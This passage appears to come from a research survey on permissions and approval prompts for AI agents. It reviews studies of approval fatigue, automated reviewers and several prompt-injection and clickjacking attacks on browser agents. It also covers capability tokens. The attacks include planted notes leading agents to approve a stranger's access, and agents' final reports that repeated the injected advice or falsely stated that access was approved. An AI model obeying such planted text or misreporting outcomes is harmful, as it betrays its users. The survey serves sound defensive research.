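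*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) suggests inferring permissions from the user's instruction instead. The instruction often shows what the agent may use, and software could predict the rest and ask the user when its confidence is low. This would handle many more tasks than a set of buttons but, unlike a file picker, it would also treat a forged instruction as evidence of what the user wants.

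Even a correctly chosen file needs protection after the agent opens it. Roesner and colleagues control access to a resource, but they don't address what an application does with the data, and they let applications use the network by default. An agent that received one document through a file picker could still send it to a stranger. Ana would need a second trusted control for sending that displays the recipient and the attachment.

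## How well do people judge the actions they are asked to approve?

A truthful confirmation prompt protects Ana only if she reads it and refuses when she should. In the tests described so far, programmed rules or language models decided whether to approve actions. Other studies have had people decide, and the companies that make agents have published figures about their own users.

### Lessons from phones and browsers

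Software asked people for permission long before agents did. Android phones once displayed a screen of permissions whenever someone installed an application, but few users attended to these screens or understood them, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. People also become less attentive to requests they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, cites research that found this effect with security warnings.

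Browser warnings worked better. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* reported on more than 25 million warnings shown to real Firefox and Chrome users. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encryption. The researchers still advised designers to limit how many warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

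A browser displays a warning when it has detected a problem. But when an agent asks for approval, it is usually for a harmless step in a task the user requested, so the user soon learns that "approve" is nearly always the right answer.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the same product presents for approval.

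In a more direct experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

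The testers' own files were not at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than people at work. The decline may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic published the results to support replacing prompts with an automated reviewer. Even so, the 13.6 per cent figure is worrying unless the test environment made people much more careless than they would be at work.

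Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point avoided approval prompts by bypassing its permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

People give more flattering accounts of themselves. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that the prompts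 defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt told them too little to make a decision. The loss or leak was irreversible in 40 per cent of the reports that showed whether it could be undone. These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report a prompt that worked.

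### A simulated day with an agent

A user could avoid most of these prompts by deciding in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better than prompts do.

The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands, with no real accounts involved. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested, which Yan calls overreach. These seven included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

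One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, a language model that let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven excess ones. The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

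| Design | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excess than approving each action did (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (interval 3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules clearly led to fewer prompts than approving each action, but they may not have saved time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost.

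Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. The result was similar without these later recruits, with standing rules blocking 25.0 points less than approving each action.

None of the designs did well. The automated reviewer only sorted the requests, so in the first two groups a person made the final decision on every excess action, and people approved at least two-fifths of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because a user may welcome an action that goes beyond the task. For example, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, this group still approved 32 per cent of the excess actions, including requests to read bank transactions and delete an old timesheet.

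### Why the users' own rules protected less

The 35 people who wrote rules made 140 choices. They chose "ask" 114 times, "never" 16 times and "allow" 10 times, so most of their choices only postponed the decision.

The agent proposed 245 excess actions to this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. So participants had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran.

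The broad categories partly explain why people chose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport that the user had requested. That explanation doesn't work for private information, where 23 of the 35 chose "ask" even though both actions were excess and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the user had requested. But they couldn't have known what the agent would request when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice at the time.

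It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. They allowed 67 per cent of the excess actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent among people who judged every action. Some of this gap arises because people with a "never" rule for a category were not asked about it, and those who were asked were probably more permissive. But that can't explain all of it, because 60 per cent of the excess actions still ran even when those blocked by "never" rules are included in the total. Perhaps people assumed their rules had already dealt with the dangerous requests, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

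Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so a company that surveyed its users about control would not have detected the difference in protection.

### Rules made when the question comes up

People may find it easier to write a rule when they are looking at a specific request. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. If an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, ConLeash can offer the user the option to always allow such searches, but only in that folder. If the user accepts, later searches there run without a prompt, while a search of the whole home directory triggers a new one.

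Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. In ordinary prompts, "always allow" covers everything a tool can do. People chose "always allow" in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts. With ConLeash, 41.9 per cent of tool calls ran on a permission the person had already given, and 15 of the 16 people preferred ConLeash.

These people were much more willing than Yan's participants to give a permanent answer. The narrower choices may explain this, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure. Li and colleagues measured how often people chose limited permissions, but did not report how often they refused a harmful action. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and some may have clicked the narrower version for the same reason. A careless click on the narrower version would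 grant less than "always allow", but it could still do lasting harm, because someone who approved a forged request this way would let similar requests through later without being asked.

Participants also wrote prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". It slows the agent down because a language model takes nearly five seconds to interpret each new call. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing these interpretations would remove most of the delay.

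### Letting a model answer the prompts

Michael and Roesner found that the usual alternative to frequent approval prompts in the commercial agents they examined was an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Both companies that make those agents have been moving towards such reviewers. In August 2026 Anthropic made one the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude applications.

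Automatic review greatly reduces how often an agent interrupts its user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the other 720 would each have needed a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

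Anthropic's reviewer was also far better than people at spotting danger. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the number blocked from 937 to just 943.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections meant to run code, steal secrets or upload data. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and automated attackers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of reviewer to ever give firm guarantees.

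Some weaker evidence comes from real use. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Li and colleagues reached a much less favourable result. They replayed 50 real working sessions and identified 291 tool calls that went beyond what the user had earlier permitted. Claude Code's reviewer stopped six of them, or 2.1 per cent, while ConLeash, the researchers' own system, caught 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and the reviewer classified this as an ordinary file operation. The test favours ConLeash because the researchers defined a violation by the same kind of boundary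 that ConLeash enforces. Even so, the same reviewer can score 89 per cent on one test and 2.1 per cent on another because it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself and has no record of the limits implied by a user's earlier approvals.

A reviewer could instead predict each user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* used the stated preferences of 205 people to build a model that predicts which data they would let an agent share. The model was right 85.1 per cent of the time overall, and 94.4 per cent of the time for its high-confidence predictions. Being wrong about one time in seven might be tolerable for a delivery address but not for medical records.

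Some prompts become unnecessary if the user can undo the action. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the end, when the user reviews them in one summary instead of answering many prompts. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without help. The file system can't recall a sent email, so it would not have helped Ana once her agent had forwarded the bank's message.

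### What a more informative prompt costs

The prompts that remain could contain more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a study in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a limit the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the prompt displayed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
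|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most informative display cut wrongful approvals by more than half, but it took twice as long to read as the short description. People also found it more demanding and refused slightly more of the legitimate actions. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them better was too uncertain to rely on because only 20 people used each display.

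At these speeds, someone who answered 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14. Few people would tolerate that for long, and those who did would probably start to skim. The volunteers also had an unusual reason to stay alert, because on average half the requests they saw were harmful. Anthropic's testers were shown one dangerous command in a whole session, and most missed it. Long prompts are therefore best kept for a few serious actions, with a sandbox or a reviewer handling the rest.

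### When the request itself is forged

Nearly all of this research concerns an agent that goes beyond a genuine task, either by mistake or because planted text misled it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) comes closer to forgery. It tested whether 303 people could be deceived through an agent and found them widely susceptible. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make the facts easy to check. But a deceptive agent is a different problem from a stranger sending a request under the user's name.

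Proposed defences have the same gap. Michael and Roesner sorted 21 permission systems by the threats they address, and none of their categories covers an attacker who forges the user's request. Six of the systems did not define a threat, and most of the others guard against an agent that errs or follows planted instructions. Five of the 21 work out permissions from context, which typically includes the user's query and so could include a forged one.

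People's habits may also help less against forgery. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3 per cent said they were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. This helps when an agent strays from its task, but not when the task itself is forged. Nearly everyone was also more comfortable granting read-only access, but many forged requests first need to read the mailbox.

But a prompt that appears when Ana hasn't asked for anything might alarm her. In the same survey, 63.6 per cent said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. She might be less suspicious if the prompt arrived while her agent was working on another task, or seemed to come from a job she had scheduled months ago.

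A forged request could mislead an automated reviewer, just as it could mislead the classifier in Claude's browser extension. OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. A "never" rule applies no matter who made the request, so it would still work unless the forger could change the rule, as AgentForger changed approval settings.

A direct experiment would have people use an agent for ordinary work over several days, with realistic test accounts. Occasionally, the agent would receive a request they had not made, through a link, a message or a scheduled job. The same action, such as forwarding an invoice, would also come up in tasks they had set themselves, so that the researchers could tell whether people recognized the forgery or were just suspicious of the action. One group would see an ordinary prompt, another would see a prompt that named the request's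 source, and a third would have an automated reviewer instead of a prompt.

The main result would be the share of forged requests that people refused, minus the share of genuine ones they refused. Someone who approves everything or refuses everything would score zero. By this measure, participants in the study of 80 volunteers scored 37 percentage points with the shortest display and 62 with the most informative one. The researchers should also record how long people spent and whether their judgement got worse over the days. Afterwards, they could ask participants to say who they thought had made each request, because a person may refuse a forged request without realising that it was forged.

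Forgeries would have to be rare, or participants would start looking for them. If each person saw one forgery, a study would need roughly 390 people per design to reliably distinguish a 50 per cent approval rate from a 40 per cent one. Anthropic's experiment, which showed each of its 1,053 testers one altered prompt, was large enough to compare two designs.

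## What happens when the agent does the clicking?

Websites ask their users for approval too, and an agent that operates a browser can give it on a user's behalf. Suppose Ana is signed in to her firm's accounting service and asks a browser agent to summarise a guide on another website. The agent follows a link from the guide to the accounting service's consent page and presses "Approve access" for a stranger's application, and the service records that Ana approved it.

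Iqbal (2026) observes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that browsers rely on a person performing each action and seeing each page. For instance, the address bar shows a user which site she is on, but Ana may not be looking at the screen when her agent clicks.

### Why the website's checks pass

An attacker who can use a web page to persuade the agent to make a request doesn't need to send one from that page. The agent sends it from the service's own page, so the request passes all of the web's usual checks.

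| Check | What the accounting service finds |
|---|---|
| Session cookie | Ana's valid cookie, because the agent works in her browser |
| Secret token | The right token, because the agent submitted the service's own form |
| Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site | The service's own address, and "same-origin" |
| Framing ban | No frame, because the agent opened the page in a tab |
| Trusted event | A click marked as trusted, if the agent controls the browser from outside the page |

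When the agent follows a link from another site, the browser doesn't send cookies set to SameSite=Strict, so the site can treat the user as logged out. An agent that enters the address itself would normally avoid this.

The service's records don't help afterwards either. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) found that the logs could not distinguish an agent's click from the user's. *Mind the Web* (2025) proposes that agents mark their actions as their own. A service could then apply stricter rules to marked requests, such as asking Ana to sign in again before it grants access. The mark would not show whether she wanted the action, and the agent's maker would have to add it.

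### Instructions that travel between sites

The same-origin policy stops a script on the guide's website from reading or controlling the accounting service's pages. But an agent reads a page on one site and then acts on another, so it can carry both instructions and private data between them.

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described several attacks of this kind that the firm had found while assessing browsers with built-in agents. In one, planted text told the agent to open a site where the user was signed in, find her name there, and open a web address containing it. The agent's requests automatically carried her cookies. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery because the agent followed the attacker's instructions with the user's authority, though here the attacker also obtained the reply.

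Limiting the agent to approved websites did not reliably prevent data from leaking. The researchers had the agent open a non-existent subdomain of an approved site whose name contained the stolen data. The browser had to look up that name, and anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups on the network could read the data.

Another attack revived login CSRF. A page contained planted instructions and a sign-in link for the attacker's account on another service. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and signed her browser in to that account, where she might enter private information. Trail of Bits did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the flaws remain.

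For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026 and found very different designs. ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read frames from other origins. Firefox's assistant received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise it.

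Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a theft of data with Atlas. The attacker's page displayed a page from another site in a frame. It also contained instructions for the agent to include the frame in any summary, then enter the summary in a form that submitted itself. A site can block this by forbidding framing or by withholding its cookies from frames. It can't block the reverse, in which an advertisement inside the site's own page gets the agent to copy out the content around it. The researchers conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions.

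That resistance was weak in a larger test. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents handle private details on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy page, and then do an unrelated task on a second page that contained planted instructions. ChatGPT Atlas wrote the private details into the second page in 99 of 150 runs. The pages were imitations, and each combination of sites got only three runs, so the total is more informative than the result for any one combination.

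The researchers also found leaks without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary of everything on the page to be written in a text box, the agent they tested copied the framed data into the box every time. It never did this when the two sites were on separate pages and neither contained planted text.

### Rules for what may cross

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. An agent that had loaded nothing could send requests anywhere. Once it had read pages from one origin, it could send requests only to that origin, and after reading from two it could send none. This rule would have stopped Ana's agent from opening the consent page after reading the guide. It would also stop the agent from comparing prices at two shops, or copying an invoice from an email into the accounting service.

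Wang and colleagues built a less restrictive defence, SOPGuard, which records the origin of everything the agent reads. It asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into a page on another. In their tests it stopped every leak and added 2 to 6 per cent to the running time. People who use agents mainly to move information between sites would see the question often.

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that origins are the wrong thing to check. An agent can leak a private message without sending data to another origin, by posting it as a public comment on the same site. A user who asks for laptop specifications from several shops in one document, however, needs the agent to move data between origins. On the researchers' 28 test websites, between 53 and 73 per cent of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. These are worst-case rates, because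 the researchers let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. They measure what the defence permits, not how often an attack would fool a model.

Their own system, SPIDES, has website operators label parts of each page as untrusted or confidential. It hides those parts from the model and asks the user before the agent takes any action that untrusted text could have influenced. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed 67 to 86 per cent of legitimate tasks. But every website has to add the labels, and Iqbal points out that sites adopt even established protections slowly and incompletely.

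Iqbal's system, INTACT, needs no help from websites. It shows the model one element of a page at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't lead the model to press a button elsewhere on the page. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8 per cent of attacks got past this stage, compared with 73.1 per cent for an ordinary agent, and those that did could do no more than trigger a question to the user. The isolation disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks. But INTACT covers only attacks within a single page, not, for example, a note in a guide that sends the agent to a consent page.

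### Clickjacking an agent

An attacker can also change what an agent's click does without changing the agent's instructions. Jones and colleagues built an imitation blog with a visible button labelled "Enter the blog". Underneath the button, they aligned another site's hidden form for making a simulated payment. They asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from screenshots, to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the only button it could see and submitted the payment form in the user's signed-in session, without asking for confirmation. OpenAI has since added protections.

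A bank can still protect customers from this version of the attack by forbidding other sites to frame its pages, because the browser enforces the ban whether a person or an agent clicks. Defences that rely on human reactions work less well for agents. A half-second delay before a button works gives a person time to notice that something has changed. An agent that plans its click from an earlier screenshot gains nothing from the delay unless it looks again, and the delay gives the page more time to swap the button.

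Agents that read pages as text can be tricked in a different way. The software gives the model a list of the page's elements, each with an identifier, and the model names the identifier of the element to click. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that a product review could imitate an entry in this list. The fake entry described a "Read More" button but used the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to read more reviews, it bought the product instead.

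The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, whose identifiers were consecutive numbers that an attacker could predict. Claude did ask the user to confirm the click, but it didn't say which element it would click. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers. Random identifiers are an unusually easy defence to adopt, since users never see them. Filters that look for planted instructions are little help, because the review contains none.

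### When the agent misreads the screen

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) groups such failures by their result. The model looks at a picture of the screen and chooses coordinates to click, but on the real screen a different element is at those coordinates from the one it intended to press. The agent's authority and intention are genuine, but it is wrong about what it is pressing. This can happen because the model misjudges the position, someone has altered the picture, or the screen changes before the click arrives.

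The ScreenSwap demonstration used an imitation dashboard for a security team. Software between the screen and the model swapped the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". The model chose what looked like "Acknowledge Alert" and opened the dialog for resetting credentials. The swap itself took eight lines of code.

The demonstration requires an attacker who already controls the software that runs the agent, which is far more control than a hostile web page has. Such an attacker could presumably press the administrator's button directly. The swap mainly disguises the attack as an ordinary misclick, which agents make often.

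Liu and colleagues propose a separate program that checks each click before it happens. It compares the area around the click with pictures of permitted and forbidden buttons, and compares the model's stated reason for the click with examples of acceptable and dangerous purposes. In a test based on 260 real screenshots, a version that combined the two checks blocked 87 per cent of wrong clicks, but it also blocked 11 per cent of correct ones, which would make the agent tiresome to use.

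The two checks catch different problems. When safe and dangerous actions used identical grey buttons, the pictures didn't help tell them apart, but the agent's stated reasons did in all 20 cases. However, a deceived agent gives an innocent reason. In the blog attack, both the visible button and the agent's purpose were harmless, so this program would probably have allowed the payment.

### Approvals that no one requested

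An attacker doesn't need to disguise a button if a web page can be used to persuade the agent to press the real one. In Hossen's tests, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on browser-use, an open-source framework, followed planted notes and approved a third party's access or registered its address. Each note was on a different origin from the service it targeted.

In the consent scenario, the user had asked only for a summary, but an application called Billing Export Helper requested access to an account called Billing Workspace. The consent page had a single button, "Approve access". In the webhook scenario, the user had asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, without naming an address.

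Hossen compared the attacks with three other conditions and ran most of them with and without a defence called the authority envelope gate, which makes the service check each request against the user's task.

| Condition | What the task authorised | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No access grant or webhook address | Completed in 73 of 73 runs | Service refused it in 70 of 70 runs |
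| Benign | Same as in the attack, but with a harmless note | No request in 19 runs | No request in 73 runs |
| Authorised | The exact application and account, or the exact address | Completed in 19 of 19 runs | Completed in 73 of 73 runs |
| Near-miss | The same application, but a different account | Not tested | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the wrong request in 5 of 5 runs and the service refused it; GPT-5.5 sent none in 8 |

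The near-miss condition shows that a model may fail to compare two names even when it has both. The task named an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the request on the page was for access to Billing Workspace. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference, did not approve the request, and explained why. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the account on the page every time.

In all 53 unprotected consent attacks, the consent page showed the risk by displaying a permission whose name included the word "privileged". In ten of those runs, the page also included a request to review the details first, but this made no difference to the outcome.

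Under other conditions, the attacks sometimes failed. On an earlier version of the pages, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A vaguer note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4. The test service also did not ask for a password or an administrator's approval, which a real service might require before granting sensitive access.

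### A policy the model could read

Developers often respond to such failures by adding an instruction for the model. Hossen tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5, telling it that only the user's task could authorise a grant, that text on web pages was untrusted, and that it should refuse unrelated approvals and finish the summary. The agent still approved the stranger's access in 7 of 10 attacks. It also failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals that the user had requested.

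The same instruction seemed to work much better on the earlier version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages used web addresses that named each party's role, marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code, and used the standard vocabulary of consent screens. The model may have relied on these clues, which a real attacker would leave out. The versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which clue mattered. With ten runs each, the true attack success rates are also uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals are about 35 to 93 per cent for the neutral pages and 0.3 to 45 per cent for the earlier, labelled ones.

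Anyone who tests such an instruction should therefore use pages that don't reveal the answer. A company that had tested the instruction only on the labelled pages might have released an agent that approved most attacks.

### The authority envelope gate

The gate enforces the same policy in the service's own software. Before the agent opens any page, the system records the authority envelope, the set of access grants that the user's task authorises, with their exact parameters. When a request arrives, the service works out what access it would grant and completes the request only if that grant is in the envelope.

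For a consent request, *t* is the application, the account and the scope (the permissions the application would receive). For a webhook, *t* is the address. If the user asks only for a summary, the task authorises no grants, so *E* is empty and the service refuses every approval. In the near-miss condition, *E* contained the application Billing Export Helper with the account Billing Workspace Archive. The request was for the same application but the account Billing Workspace, so it did not match. If the envelope had listed only the application, the service would have accepted the wrong account.

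The agents sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs protected by the gate, so the gate didn't make them any harder to persuade. Some tried again after a refusal, bringing the total to 103 requests, and the service refused every one. A page could influence what the agent sent but not the envelope, because the system had fixed the envelope before the agent read the page.

The perfect score follows from the design, since the envelope was empty and the agent had no other way to complete the action. The experiment is a better test of how reliably the agents reached the gate and whether legitimate approvals got through. Even that test was easy, because the researcher either wrote the envelope by hand or extracted it with a program that recognised two forms of request, and the authorised tasks used those forms. The 73 successes don't show how well software would extract an envelope from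 requests that people phrase in many different ways.

### What the gate depends on

If the software overlooks something the user asked for, the envelope is wrong and the service refuses a legitimate request. If the software reads too much into her words, the service may grant access she never wanted. The envelope must also include the scope. In the test, the service compared the scope with its own record of the request. But a real application chooses which permissions to request, and even the application the user intended could ask for too many.

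The envelope has to reach the service through a channel that web pages cannot write to. The service must also recognise when an agent is driving the session, which the usual cookies and headers do not reveal. An organisation that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agent and the service, so it could arrange this fairly easily. Ana's small firm would have to wait for its accounting service to add support.

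Some of the checking could happen closer to the user, in the agent's browser. A webhook registration contains the whole address, so the browser could compare that address with the envelope before sending the registration. A consent request may refer to details that only the service holds, and then the service has to make the comparison. A gate protects only the action it covers, so an attacker could steer the agent to an unprotected action with the same effect.

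Like the Verifiable Action Card, the gate assumes that the user wrote the task. If a link submits a prompt in Ana's name to give the stranger's application access, the envelope will contain that application and the service will approve it.

### The cost of naming the target

With the gate, the user has to name what she authorises, as in "Approve access for Billing Export Helper to Billing Workspace". If she writes "complete any pending setup tasks", the service refuses the registration even if the address in the guide is legitimate, and she has to restate the task with the full address. Hossen did not measure how often people would have to do this.

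Writing one more sentence is little extra work for a rare action with lasting effects, such as giving an outside company access to an account. It is more annoying for someone who connects services every day and uses an agent to avoid looking up names and addresses. She may also copy the address from the guide without checking it. The envelope would then contain the attacker's address, and the gate would accept it. Naming the target protects her only if she knows the right one or gets it from a source she trusts.

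### The agent's final report

An agent can also pass the planted instruction on to its user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's final report listed approving the access request as a next step, usually in the note's own words. Two other reports stated that the access had been approved, although the service had refused it. None mentioned that the request had nothing to do with the task.

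Ana has more reason to believe this report than an email from a stranger, because it comes from her own agent and answers a question she asked. If she follows the advice, she opens the consent page and presses the button herself. The gate checks requests from agents, so it would not stop her.

The wording of the refusal seems to have mattered. In the webhook scenario, the error page said that the service could not add the address, and every final report correctly described the registration as unsuccessful. In the consent scenario, the error page said only that the review could not be completed, which an agent could easily mistake for unfinished work. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user rather than through the agent. Ana, for example, would get a short notice that the service had refused Billing Export Helper access because her task did not include it.

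## Can a token carry what the user authorised?

Hossen's gate keeps the list of permitted grants at the service and compares each request with it. The agent could instead send the permission with the request, in a credential that the service checks. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that names a resource or action and grants the right to it. If Ana's agent held only a token to read her work calendar this afternoon, a stranger's link could not make it forward her mail.

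### A name and a right in one credential

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because it used its own permission to write to a file the customer had named. With capabilities, the customer would have passed the compiler a credential for the output file instead of a name. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have had no credential for it, so the compiler would not have needed a rule about which names to refuse.

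A session cookie, by contrast, identifies Ana, and the server then allows whatever she may do. The secret token that protects a web form grants no permission, although it looks more like a capability. The bank uses it only to detect forgeries and still relies on her cookie for permission. A capability token for a payment would authorise a specific amount to a specific payee, and it would work without the cookie.

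Ana's mail connector probably uses OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people approve an application's access to an account. When she approves, the service gives the application an access token with one or more scopes, such as permission to read mail. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, object that a scope specifies a kind of action but not its details. A bank can ask Ana whether her agent may make transfers, but the bank can't tell from her answer that she meant $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a scope for reading files doesn't specify which documents the task needs or when it ends.

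OAuth has extensions that help. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists one that limits a token to a particular service and another, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets an application request a permission with exact details. The second could express "$100 to Bob". But Sharma and colleagues point out that Ana would then have to approve each step of a longer task, and that some details don't exist when she gives the instruction. If she asks to pay off a quarter of her credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the card company reports the balance.

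An agent can also lose the benefit of a capability by keeping a token for the whole mailbox and using it in whatever conversation comes next, which turns the token into ambient authority again. To prevent this, each task needs its own token.

### A calendar token that expires at six

In 2014, Google researchers introduced a token called a macaroon. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, a macaroon carries a list of conditions, and a service accepts the token only if every condition is true.

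Suppose Ana wants her agent to find a free hour in her work calendar today. The calendar service creates a root key, *k*, for this macaroon alone and never shares it. It also chooses an identifier, "ana-204", which is just a label for looking up *k* and Ana's account. It then computes a code with HMAC, the same function that signs webhooks:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "ana-204")

A token with this code would open all of Ana's calendars. Her calendar program therefore adds two restrictions before it gives the agent anything, each time using the previous code as the key:

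*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only the work calendar")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "before 18:00 on 7 December")

The agent receives the identifier, the two restrictions in plain text and *s*₂, but neither of the earlier codes. When it asks to read the calendar, the service starts from *k*, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with *s*₂. If they match, the service checks the request against both restrictions.

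| What the agent tries on 7 December | What the service finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the work calendar at 15:00 | The code matches and both restrictions hold | Accept |
| Read the private calendar at 15:00 | The code matches, but the first restriction fails | Refuse |
| Read the work calendar at 18:30 | The code matches, but the second restriction fails | Refuse |
| Delete the time limit from the token | The service computes *s*₁, which differs from *s*₂ | Refuse |
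| Change 18:00 to 20:00 | The code does not match | Refuse |
| Add "only free and busy times", with a new code *s*₃ | The code matches and the service applies three restrictions | Accept, but show less |

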